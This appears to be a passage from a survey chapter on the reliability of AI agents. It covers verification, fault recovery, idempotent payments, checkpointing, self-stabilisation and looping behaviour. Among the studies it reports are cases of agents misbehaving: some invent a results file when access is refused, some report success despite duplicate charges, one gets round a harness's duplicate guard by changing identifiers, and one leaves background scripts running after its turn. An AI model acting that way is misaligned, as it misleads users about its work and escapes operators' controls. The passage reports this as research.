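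*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of the balance because it includes successful runs. The researchers studied ten agents on command-line tasks, found the first complete solution in each run, and used the benchmark's official tests to determine whether it was correct. They used language models to judge what the agent's own checks had concluded.

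Agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of runs. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected. Out of 100 wrong solutions, roughly 39 went undetected, 31 were detected but not repaired, and 30 were repaired. When agents flagged a solution as wrong, they were right 93% of the time, but solutions that passed their checks were correct only 52% of the time. The repairs also show that the total lack of success in Wang and colleagues' sample is not typical of agents.

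Failure to use evidence is therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it. The clearest cases are the 31 solutions that agents knew were wrong but didn't repair, although some agents may have tried and lacked the skill. For the 39 undetected ones, the agent had a terminal and could have run more tests, so it could often have obtained the missing evidence. Agents could also find evidence of many silent tool faults. For example, an agent that checks a table's row count before adding up the rows can discover that half are missing, but it has to check even when nothing looks wrong.

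## Fault recovery: returning to a correct state

In the tests on command-line tasks, agents repaired only about half of the wrong solutions they had noticed. Once a system has detected an error, it must still return to a correct state, and by then the error may have reached other programs or people. Engineers use five main methods for this, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Method | What the system does | When it works |
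|---|---|---|
| Retry | Makes the same request again | The fault is temporary and a second execution would do no harm |
| Rollback | Returns to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state | The checkpoint is older than the error and covers everything the error changed |
| Compensation | Takes a new action that offsets an old one, such as a refund | Such an action exists and the system knows which effects took place |
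| Restart | Discards its working state and starts again | The error is in the working state, and copies of anything worth keeping exist elsewhere |
| Handover | Stops and passes the problem to a person | Waiting is safe, and the person can find out what happened and act on it |

A system can safely retry an idempotent action, which has the same effect whether done once or several times. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not.

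When restoring saved data cannot undo an effect, the system has to compensate with further actions. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel and then finds no rental car, it can cancel the hotel and then the flight. Database designers use the term "saga" for a sequence of steps that each have a compensating action. Compensation rarely restores the exact starting point, since the airline may keep a fee, and the recipient of a mistaken email still has it after an apology.

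Researchers at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, ran a programme called recovery-oriented computing. They assumed that bugs are inevitable and that people cause about half of all system failures. They therefore aimed to make recovery fast, which raises availability just as making failures rarer does. They proposed dividing a service into isolated parts that can restart separately, giving operators an undo function for the whole system, and regularly testing the recovery mechanisms on live equipment. Undo matters because most mistakes by operators, like most by language-model agents, are valid commands that cause no crash.

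Agents also break assumptions that usually hold for ordinary software, for example that a retry repeats the request exactly and that an intact checkpoint contains correct data. An agent may word the request differently when it retries, and its memory can be intact but false. Rolling back an agent also doesn't undo the emails and payments it has already sent.

### Repeat the call, change it or stop

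When a tool returns an error, an agent must decide whether to repeat the call, correct it or tell the user that it cannot continue. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied how this choice depends on where the error message appears. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on temporary errors, errors whose messages identified a value to correct, and errors that the agent could not fix, such as a missing permission.

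In the first experiment, five of six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases when the error message stayed in the tool's output. The same five almost always acted correctly on temporary and correctable errors when a separate note restated the message. But in this setup the failed call was also removed from the context, which caused serious problems in Llama models. In a later experiment, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after an unfixable error in 95% of cases with the original message. This fell to 2% with the note when the failed call was removed, and rose to 100% when the failed call stayed and the note followed in a new user message. Models outside the Llama family did about equally well on average with the note whether the failed call was removed or kept.

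Woo and colleagues then built the better version into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with broken tools, it raised the success rate on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 points for larger ones. On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks that also includes silent data corruption, it made no measurable difference. The gains were limited partly by how well the software recognized faults, as it gave the correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. Telling agents the exact type of each fault raised success by another 16.8 points for the smaller models and 18.5 points for the larger ones. A pass on ToolMaze can also mean only that the agent correctly gave up on a permanently broken tool.

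In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in 7 runs and wrote a results file with invented data in 5. For temporary errors, however, the note states that a retry should succeed. This advice is dangerous for payments, and Woo and colleagues recommend limiting it to calls that are safe to repeat.

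### A payment without a confirmation

Suppose an agent sends a $250 hotel deposit and receives no reply within 30 seconds. The request may have been lost, the bank may have taken the money but its reply was lost, or the request may still be in a queue. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. The table shows how many times the customer pays.

| What happened | Retry at once | Assume success | Check the account, retry if nothing is there | Retry with the same key |
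|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request got lost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The reply got lost | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The request is in a queue | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The key in the last column is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent can therefore resend the request until it gets a reply.

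Checking the account doesn't reveal a queued request, because the payment hasn't gone through yet. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a limit on how long a request may stay in the queue. An agent that always completes the payment within an hour when its first request is lost must send a second request within that hour. If the first request is instead queued and the bank executes it after two hours, the agent sees the same things during the first hour, so it also sends the second request and the customer pays twice.

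If the bank guarantees that no request stays in the queue for more than ten minutes, the agent can wait that long, plus any delay before payments show up in the account, and then check whether the payment is there. Few services document such a limit. In one of Li's tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and the distribution implies that about 13% of the late requests were still outstanding after an hour.

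Li measured how agents deal with these cases in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and social media. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, and a program compared the results with a complete record of what the services had done. The agents had instructions to perform every action exactly once. When only the reply got lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. When the request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, which the agent cannot see, 74% of their runs had a duplicate.

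The duplicate rate across the tests fell from 28% to 4% when every service accepted keys. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs without further changes. Automatic retries in the software below the agent cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a user could not rely on its report to find a duplicate charge.

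An agent that can't tell whether a payment went through can also ask a person. Li's agents could ask a simulated operator who knew the true outcome and answered after 15 minutes. A real operator may have to call the bank and will need the payment's time, amount and recipient, so a useful request includes these details.

Idempotency keys also expire. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a draft internet standard lets a server discard them after a period of its choosing, so the longest possible delay between two attempts has to be shorter than that period. If a bank keeps keys for 24 hours, an agent that stalls on Friday and retries with the same key on Monday may charge the customer again. An agent that runs for months is much more likely to have such a gap than one that runs for ten minutes.

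Payment systems for agents don't always require this protection. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a draft in which the service adds an amount to the total spent before it replies. If the reply is lost, a retry can count the amount twice. A checkout system in the same study requires keys in its ordinary web interface but leaves them optional in its MCP version.

### Agents that change the key

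A key protects against duplicates only if the agent reuses it for the same operation. This is difficult when agents write short programs that make several changes in a row, as many do. If the third change fails, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the whole program. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 13,988 recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, email, payment and other apps, and found 1,897 programs that had failed after at least one call meant to change data. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the program and made those calls again.

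The researchers replayed a sample of 200 cases and confirmed in the app databases that 145 had partly taken effect. They could judge the outcome in 143 of these. The agent's next steps did harm in 30, or an estimated 24.6% of all such cases (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In 20 of the 30, the agent duplicated something; in four it deleted the user's data; and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. None of the agents had repaired the damage by the end. Some of the new mistakes might have happened without the failure. Nearly all the confirmed cases involve the shopping app, and most of the models are now old.

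In a small follow-up with 17 cases and one model, gpt-oss-20b, the model had to attach an identifier to each change, and the harness carried out only one change per identifier. Harm occurred in 5 cases, compared with 6 without identifiers and 7 when the harness also blocked every change that lacked one. In a variant where the completed calls already had identifiers, the harness reported a conflict three times when the agent repeated finished work, and each time the agent got around it by choosing a new identifier.

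These results seem to contradict Li's, where offering keys removed most duplicates. Li's agents usually retried a single call, which made the key easy to copy, while the agents in AppWorld rewrote entire programs. The follow-up also used only one fairly small model. But both studies found the same weakness. In Li's tests, every remaining duplicate came from an agent that left out the key at first or changed it on the retry.

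The harness could compute the key from the content of the call, so that the agent cannot change it by accident. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases, depending on how strictly the harness compares calls. It would also have matched legitimate changes in 30 cases, most of them harmless. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again. It would not have stopped any of the six recoveries in which the agent made a new mistake, because a wrong order placed for the first time has no earlier call to match.

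*Mnemosyne* (2026) instead identifies a payment by the debt it settles. In its example, an agent tries to pay a hotel deposit again under a new key. The system refuses because its records already contain a payment for that deposit. This prevents duplicate payments when an agent rewords a request, but somebody has to define what each payment is for, which is easier for a hotel deposit than for an open-ended shopping trip.

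### Preventing duplicates and finding out what happened

A system can avoid making a payment twice and still not know whether the first attempt went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested separately whether systems could avoid repeating an action and whether they could determine its outcome. Xu replayed 96 saved model responses in 7,513 trials on each of two computers and injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes just before and just after an action. The full system wrote each planned action to a ledger before sending it, attached a stable key to the action, and after a crash queried the target service to find out what had happened, a step called reconciliation.

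In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full system never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler systems did so in 117. With reconciliation removed, the full system still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came after the action, it could not determine whether the action had taken effect. An agent would need that information to decide, for example, whether to send a customer a receipt.

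That result arose partly because the system was designed to report an unfinished action as uncertain and not send it again. If the service returns the original result for a repeated key, as in Li's simulation, sending the request again with the same key resolves the uncertainty. Reconciliation remains useful when the key has expired or the service doesn't store results.

Some requests are safe to repeat even without a key. In another test with lost and delayed replies, the simpler systems duplicated every new alert and every ticket update, but never a change to a case's status. The service accepted a status change only if the case still had its old status, so it rejected the second copy.

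The protection made the system about seven times slower, cutting it from 20.6 to 3.0 actions per second on the slower computer. This would hardly matter to a language-model agent, since the typical delay was about a tenth of a second. A larger problem is that the system refused to mark an action as complete without a saved record. When Xu made record-saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The large number of trials also makes the study look broader than it is, since they come from only 24 constructed cases and a target service that Xu built.

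### How often to save a checkpoint

A system that saves too often wastes time on saving, and one that saves too rarely loses a lot of work when it fails. John Young published an approximate solution in 1974. Let *C* be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, *M* the mean time between failures and *τ* the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share *C*/*τ* of the running time. A failure comes halfway between two checkpoints on average, so it destroys *τ*/2 of work, and this happens once in every period *M*. The total share of time lost is

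*f*(*τ*) = *C*/*τ* + *τ*/(2*M*)

The loss is smallest where the slope of this curve is zero:

−*C*/*τ*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, which gives *τ* = √(2*CM*)

If a save takes one minute and the system fails once a day, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 1,440), or about 54 minutes. Saving and repeated work then take up 3.7% of the time. Saving twice or half as often raises this only to 4.7%, so the interval doesn't need to be exact. Saving once every eight hours would raise it to about 17%.

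The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, that the interval is much shorter than the time between failures, and that the system detects each failure immediately. Late detection mainly affects how many checkpoints to keep. If an error goes undetected for three hours, the three or four newest checkpoints contain it, so the system should keep at least five.

An agent can often save its state with less delay while it waits for the model to respond. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses these pauses to save the sandbox, the isolated environment where an agent runs its commands. It supports agents during training, when thousands of runs may depend on the same servers. If all but six seconds of a one-minute save overlap with the pauses, the best interval between saves under Young's formula falls from 54 to 17 minutes.

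Belayer also addresses faults that the agent should never see. In one run, Zhou and colleagues caused the sandbox to run out of memory. The model mistook the error message for part of its programming task and began to work on memory use, leaving the real bug unfixed. If a tool breaks, the agent needs the error message so it can try another approach. But when the harness can repair its own sandbox, it can restore the state from before the fault without showing the agent the message.

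### Restoring files and context together

A checkpoint for an agent has to contain both its context and its working files. If only one is restored, the context may describe file changes that have been undone or omit changes that remain. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves both each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a short note about what went wrong. The harness restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note.

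The researchers tested rewinding on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checked in order. With GPT-5.4, the success rate was 87.8% when the agent could rewind after a mistake and 62.2% when it just continued. In another test, they took 50 stuck runs and continued each one both ways from the same point. The agent completed 30% with rewinding and 8% without.

One task shows why neither continuing nor starting over was enough. The agent had to repair a software library and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. A program run with a wrong setting overwrote these files. An agent that continued could create new broken files but couldn't recover the exact originals. An agent that started over got the originals back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it never met all the requirements in 26 attempts. An agent that rewound to the moment before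 the program ran kept its repairs, recovered the original test files, and completed the task.

Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full rewinding | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding at all, presumably because the agent forgot changes that were still in the files. Rewinding without the note also did more harm than good, probably because the agent repeated a mistake it no longer remembered.

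The benchmark particularly suits this method. Many of its tasks include operations that are hard to undo, and after every attempt a program reported which requirement the agent had failed to meet. Most agents in practical use don't get this feedback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an independent set of command-line tasks, rewinding raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also does not restore anything outside the agent's own folder, such as the renamed chat account.

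### Choosing a restore point

The newest checkpoint is often the wrong one to restore. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the first fault usually came early and the failure became visible much later, so most checkpoints saved in between would have contained the error.

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the newest saved state from the newest state that is still eligible for use. In its example, an agent saves an approved version of a document, A, and later an edit, B, that fails a required check. If a tool then breaks, the system should return to A even though B is newer. Before continuing, it must check that A's approval still applies and that the next action is allowed. Retrying may be fine for a document edit but not for a payment that might already have gone through. If no combination of checkpoint and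 action is permitted, the system should stop or ask a person.

Zhang and Liu tested this idea with four fixed scenarios and 20 pairs of file-editing tasks. An agent could restore the rejected version perfectly, repair it and finish with a valid document, so neither the accuracy of the restoration nor the final result revealed that it had chosen the wrong version. That choice can still matter if the rejected version failed a check that nobody repeats at the end. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules for which versions were eligible, so their tests don't show whether an agent could work out eligibility for itself.

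A checkpoint that was correct when it was saved may no longer match conditions outside the system. *DART* (2026) examines cases in which other work already depends on the step that the system needs to undo. If an agent chooses a flight and then pays for a hotel near the airport, restoring its state from before it chose the flight will not cancel the hotel booking. Restoring old state can also bring back permissions that have since expired or been revoked.

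*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses a language model to find a restore point in two stages. The model first picks a range of checkpoints that ends before the decision that led to the failure and doesn't go back further than is useful. It then chooses one checkpoint in that range, excluding known dead ends. Its input also includes how often the agent has already returned to each checkpoint, which may help keep recovery from looping.

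Stored memory is harder to roll back because errors spread through it. If an agent copies a false note into a summary and bases a plan on that summary, deleting the note leaves the summary and the plan in place. Ding and colleagues therefore count state as recoverable only if what the agent derived from it and the decisions it affected can also be corrected. In the 435 works they classified, researchers focused much more on storing and retrieving memories than on repairing them.

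### Dijkstra's self-stabilising ring

Sometimes no good checkpoint exists, or nobody knows which one is good. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra showed in 1974 that some systems can recover anyway. A system is self-stabilising if it has two properties:

- **Convergence:** from any starting state, it reaches a correct state in a finite number of steps.
- **Closure:** once in a correct state, it stays in correct states as long as no new fault occurs.

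Dijkstra's example is a ring of computers that share something only one of them may use at a time, such as a printer. The right to use it is called a token, and exactly one computer should have it. Each computer can see only its own number and that of the computer before it. In a ring of four computers, A, B, C and D, the numbers run from 0 to 3, and the rules are:

- A has a token if its number equals D's. To pass the token on, it adds 1 to its number, with 0 following 3.
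- B, C and D each have a token if their number differs from that of the computer before them. To pass the token on, they copy that number.

Suppose a fault has scrambled the numbers to 2, 0, 3 and 1, which gives three computers a token. The computers may act in any order, and this is one possibility:

| Action | A | B | C | D | Computers with a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | B, C, D |
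| D copies C | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | B, C |
| C copies B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | B, D |
| B copies A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | C, D |
| D copies C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | C |
| C copies B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | D |
| D copies C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | A |
| A adds 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | B |

After four actions only one token is left, and from then on it travels around the ring. The number of tokens can never rise, because a computer that acts loses its token and can create at most one, at the next computer. The number can't fall to zero either, because if B, C and D have no token, all four numbers are equal, which gives A a token.

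The ring always ends up with one token because only A can create new numbers. B, C and D hold at most three different numbers at the start, so they lack at least one of the four possible numbers. As A counts upwards, it eventually reaches a missing number. It then has to wait until that number has passed through B and C to D, when all four numbers are the same and only A has a token. This argument fails with too few numbers. If the four computers could use only 0 and 1, three tokens could circulate forever.

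No computer has to detect the fault. This is a great advantage in a large ring, where no single computer can see two tokens that are far apart. But the method offers no protection during recovery. While three computers have a token, all three may use the printer, and recovery will not fix the pages that were mixed up. The method guarantees recovery only from errors in the numbers, so the rules themselves must remain intact.

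### Correct states for an open-ended agent

Dijkstra could say exactly which states of the ring are correct, and the same is possible for some of the jobs that agents do. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing servers, repeatedly compares the number of running copies of a service with the number its operator asked for. If three copies should be running and only two are, it starts another, whatever happened to the missing one. An agent that keeps a product list consistent with a warehouse database could work the same way.

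For a request such as "make this business grow", nobody can list the correct states in advance, but parts of the state can still have clear conditions. For example, the cash in the agent's records should equal the bank balance after allowing for pending payments, and every open order should have a supplier. A harness can restore these conditions automatically, but an agent can meet them all without having a sensible business plan.

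Closure is an even bigger problem, because a language model can make a new mistake without any outside fault. At best, such an agent is correct most of the time. If it has a 1% chance per step of leaving a correct state and a 10% chance per step of returning, it will spend about 91% of its time in correct states. That is good enough for a product list that the agent can correct later, but not for payments, where one wrong step may be permanent.

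Re-reading the environment can provide the convergence that a saved checkpoint cannot. After a restart, an agent can list its files, look up its stock and read the bank balance again, so its old beliefs about them no longer matter. This works only for what the environment still contains. In the simulated company, a new agent would find an account named Alex Turner in the user directory, but without a log it would not know that the account had been renamed. The environment is also unlikely to reveal a request still in a queue, why an earlier approach failed or what the user meant by an ambiguous instruction.

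An agent that relies on re-reading therefore still needs a small permanent record of the user's instructions, promises to other people, the keys of unfinished operations and the old value of anything the agent is about to change. It has to save the keys and old values before it acts, because a crash may prevent it from saving them afterwards.

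## Stuck and compulsive behaviour

Stuck behaviour is continued activity or waiting that makes no progress and that the system does not end by itself. For example, an agent may keep retrying, restarting or re-reading its surroundings without getting closer to finishing its task. The term excludes a program that has crashed and stopped. A stuck system keeps using money, electricity and other people's time, and it may appear to be working or waiting normally.

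### Deadlock, livelock and three other ways to get stuck

In a **deadlock**, each part of a system waits for another, so none of them can act. Suppose one agent has locked a customer file and needs the invoice file, while a second has locked the invoice file and needs the customer file. Neither will release its file until it gets the other one, so both wait forever. Designers can prevent this by making every agent lock files in the same order. Both agents must then lock the customer file first, and whichever gets it can lock the invoice file too.

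In a **livelock**, the parts keep acting, but their reactions to each other prevent progress, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping aside in the same direction. If two agents release their files after a conflict and both try again exactly one second later, they will collide again. Random delays solve this, because if each agent tosses a coin to choose between waiting one and two seconds, the chance of ten more collisions in a row is about 0.1%.

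A single system can get stuck in a **repeating cycle** of a few states, as when a robot moves back and forth between two rooms.

A **metastable failure** is an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. Nathan Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in 2021. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 700, and clients try up to three times if they get no answer. A network fault lasting a few seconds makes every client retry, which raises the load to 2,100 per second. The server now answers so late that clients have already given up and retried, which keeps the load at 2,100 after the network recovers. To end the overload, operators must cut new requests to below 333 per second, so that three attempts at each total less than 1,000. Limiting retries to 10% of normal traffic from the start would have kept the load at 770.

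In psychology, **perseveration** means continuing a response after it no longer fits the situation. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and is told only whether each choice is right. The tester then changes the rule without warning. People with frontal lobe damage often keep using the old rule, even though the tester keeps telling them they are wrong.

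A remedy for one of these problems can be useless or harmful for another. Random delays don't end a deadlock, because agents that wait forever never try again. Restarting one of the agents ends the deadlock, but restarting an overloaded server only exposes it to the same flood of retries. The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply had no deadlock to break, though it seemed to, because nobody was waiting for it.

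### A patient retry, a guard and a digger wasp

A system can repeat an action many times without being stuck. Suppose an agent needs data from a telescope that is offline for three days of repairs. It checks once an hour and gets the same error 72 times. This is sensible, because each check uses few resources and the telescope should come back without the agent's help. The agent would be stuck if it kept checking after the observatory announced that the telescope had closed for good.

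A guard who walks the same route every hour and finds nothing isn't stuck either. The job is to make sure no door goes unchecked for more than an hour, and every round achieves that. The job has no end state, so how close the guard is to finishing is the wrong measure of progress.

The best-known story of mindless repetition is about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow and then drags the cricket inside. In the nineteenth century, the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while she was inside. The wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre did this 40 times, and she repeated the inspection every time. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter later made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks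 intelligent but follows a rigid routine.

The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story's history in 2013 and found that the evidence had always been mixed. Fabre had observed another colony in which wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions, and later observers also saw varied behaviour. Retellings usually left this out. Keijzer criticised cognitive scientists for repeating an anecdote with a clear message that the observations did not support.

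Even Fabre's most persistent wasp doesn't clearly meet the definition of stuck behaviour. Fabre undid her progress each time, and he stopped without finding out whether she ever would. A cricket that has moved may also indicate a change near the burrow, which would make another inspection worthwhile.

### What "compulsive" means for a machine

A machine behaves compulsively when it repeats an action even though its own information shows that the action does not serve the goal. The term does not imply that the machine feels urges, anxiety or relief. Compulsive behaviour is called perseveration when the action used to work, but an action that never worked can also become compulsive.

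Whether behaviour is compulsive under this definition depends on what information the system has. A heater that runs all night because somebody left a window open is wasteful but not compulsive, because it has no information about the window. An agent that tries to log in again after receiving twenty messages saying that the account is closed is behaving compulsively.

In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) uses a broader concept, calling a machine "neurotic" if its behaviour follows a coherent internal logic but looks counterproductive to an observer who knows the real situation. That would cover both the heater and the agent. The narrower definition is more useful for repairs, because the heater needs a sensor, while the agent needs to use information it already has.

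### How loops start

Howard's simplest example is a robot on a grid. Each cell has a number for how strongly the robot has learned to avoid it, and the robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest number. Cell A (0.1) borders cell B (0.3) and two cells with 0.9, so the robot moves from A to B. B borders A and two cells with 0.4, so the robot moves back to A and alternates between the two forever. It is stuck but not compulsive, because it keeps no record of where it has been.

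Howard proposes a small penalty for undoing the last move. Here, a penalty above 0.3 is enough, because returning to A then costs more than 0.4 and the robot picks another cell. This doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches its goal, since it could still circle through three cells without undoing a move. He therefore adds a detector that stores recent positions and flags any short cycle that persists. He also describes paralysis, in which a robot keeps planning but never moves. If two routes are almost equally good and committing to one has a small cost, waiting a moment longer can look best every time the robot plans. These are constructed examples, so they show how such loops can arise but not how often they do.

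Language models can get into loops because they base each new word on the text so far, including their own output. Jin Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that the more often a sentence had already appeared, the more likely a model was to repeat it. A small rise in probability at each repetition makes a long loop much more likely. If the chance of another repetition is always 20%, the probability of five in a row is 0.03%. If it rises from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%, the probability is 3.5%. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer models have overcome this problem in many cases, but that models which reason before answering can still get stuck in loops. Errors in the context lead to further errors in a similar way.

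Agents, however, can be more likely to repeat an action when the record of it is missing from their context. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this at 300 decision points from runs of the small model Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that agents solve by calling tools. The model repeated its most recent completed call in 3.3% of samples when the context contained the call and its result, and in 48.8% when the researchers deleted this record. The record seems to lose influence as more text follows it. At points where the agent had looped, the repetition rate was 4.9% if the history ended right after the original call and 16.5% with the full history.

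A recovery method can also cause a loop by triggering the same fault again. On 21 January 2004, less than three weeks after landing on Mars, NASA's Spirit rover stopped sending useful data. Its flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, had collected thousands of files. Each time the computer started, it loaded a directory of these files into its working memory, which ran out of space. The computer responded by restarting, which loaded the directory again. It restarted more than 60 times and stayed awake when it should have been asleep, which drained the batteries. Engineers broke the loop by commanding the rover to start without its flash memory, then deleted files.

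Restarting would have been the right response to a damaged value in working memory, but this fault was in storage that survived the restart. A system can protect itself by counting restarts in storage that also survives them, and starting in a reduced mode after, say, three failures in an hour. An agent that crashes whenever it loads its own notes has the same problem and can use the same protection.

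### How often agents repeat themselves

Government institutes from several countries and the European Commission tested two openly released models, E and F, on cybersecurity exercises. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (January 2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues counted an action as repetitive if the agent made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row. This happened in 12.4% of Model F's samples and 28.9% of Model E's. In 3.6% of Model F's samples and 55.3% of Model E's, they also found consecutive pieces of written reasoning that were more than 75% similar.

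In one example, Model E wrote on two consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system did not respond to tool calls. Each time, it wrote out a request for the tool that ends the run, but the run continued. Seah and colleagues count this as stagnant reasoning, but it also suggests that the agent's means of ending the run was not working. Still, faults in the test environment probably don't explain why Model E repeated itself more than Model F, because a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed runs, compared with 40% of Model F's.

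Chen and colleagues use a looser definition, counting a run as looping if any call and its result exactly match an earlier step. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. The rate rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised older steps once the history exceeded 4,096 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, looped in 21.3% of runs with its full history and 34.3% with summaries. The threshold for Gemini was only 1,400 tokens, so that its fairly short runs would trigger summarisation.

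Listing past actions in the summary did not stop the looping. Qwen3-8B looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs with these summaries, depending on the type. In about a quarter of runs with the standard summaries, it repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

Runs with loops also failed more often. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of runs with a loop and 68% of those without, while the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 48% and 12%. These gaps may overstate the damage from loops, because hard tasks may cause both more failures and longer runs, which give more chances to loop.

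### Loops without a stopping condition

Some loops arise because nobody wrote a limit into the software around the model. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call these infinite agentic loops and built a program that searches for them in an agent's code without running it. They applied it to 6,549 public code repositories. It flagged 74 possible cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, less than 1% of the repositories. The true number is probably higher, since the manual review measured how many alarms were correct but not how many loops the program missed. The program also doesn't look for agents that make no progress for reasons that don't appear in the code.

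In one confirmed case, the software keeps calling the model as long as the model's replies request a web search, and only the model can end the loop. The software adds every search result to the model's input, so the model has more to read each round. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 rounds. Hou and colleagues point out that popular agent frameworks offer limits, but developers may leave them out or attach them to the wrong loop. For example, a limit of 20 agent steps doesn't prevent an endless loop within one of those steps.

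Shapira and colleagues studied agents that had email accounts, a chat program and access to files on their own virtual machines. They tried to trap two of them, Ash and Flux, in endless activity:

- A researcher asked Ash to check for changed files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
- A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
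- Ash and Flux had to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.
- Each agent had to answer every message from the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question. This exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The nine-day exchange is less alarming than it sounds, because it used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day and the agents were following instructions with no end point. The background scripts are more worrying for an operator. They kept running on the owner's server after Ash's turn had ended normally, so a limit on Ash's steps would not have stopped them.

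### Why limits work although no general test can

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a test existed, someone could write a program that applies the test to itself, then runs forever if the test predicts that it will stop and stops if the test predicts that it will run forever. The test would be wrong about this program either way.

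Turing's proof rules out a perfect test for endless loops that works on all programs, but many particular cases are easy. If a robot with no memory moves around a grid of 28 cells by a fixed rule, within 28 moves it must return to a cell it has already visited, and it will then repeat the same route forever. A language-model agent's context grows with every step, so its full state almost never repeats exactly. A repeated tool call is therefore evidence of a loop but not proof.

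A step budget requires no prediction. It stops every run after, say, 500 steps, including those that would have finished at step 501. The harness can often stop a run sooner by checking for progress. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass 12 tests, and the harness ends the run after 20 steps without a new record for tests passed. The run can then last at most 240 steps. The harness must compare each result with the record, because otherwise the agent could break and repair the same test forever. This check guarantees that the run ends, but it would also stop an agent that needs 30 steps of preparation before the first test can pass.

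### Blocked calls and reminders

A fingerprint is a short code that the harness computes from a tool call and its result to find repetitions quickly. OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, similarly treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. This can catch a loop long before a step budget runs out, but the harness still has to respond to it. Chen and colleagues compared several responses on 300 CodeGym tasks, using Qwen3-8B with summarised histories. The last two rows show their own training method, DeLoop.

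| Method | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Refuse repeated calls | 46.7%, counting refused calls | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| End the run when the agent is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Remind the agent when it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Have a stuck agent criticise its own work | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Make word choice more random | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
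| Penalise repeated words | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with examples from other tasks | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

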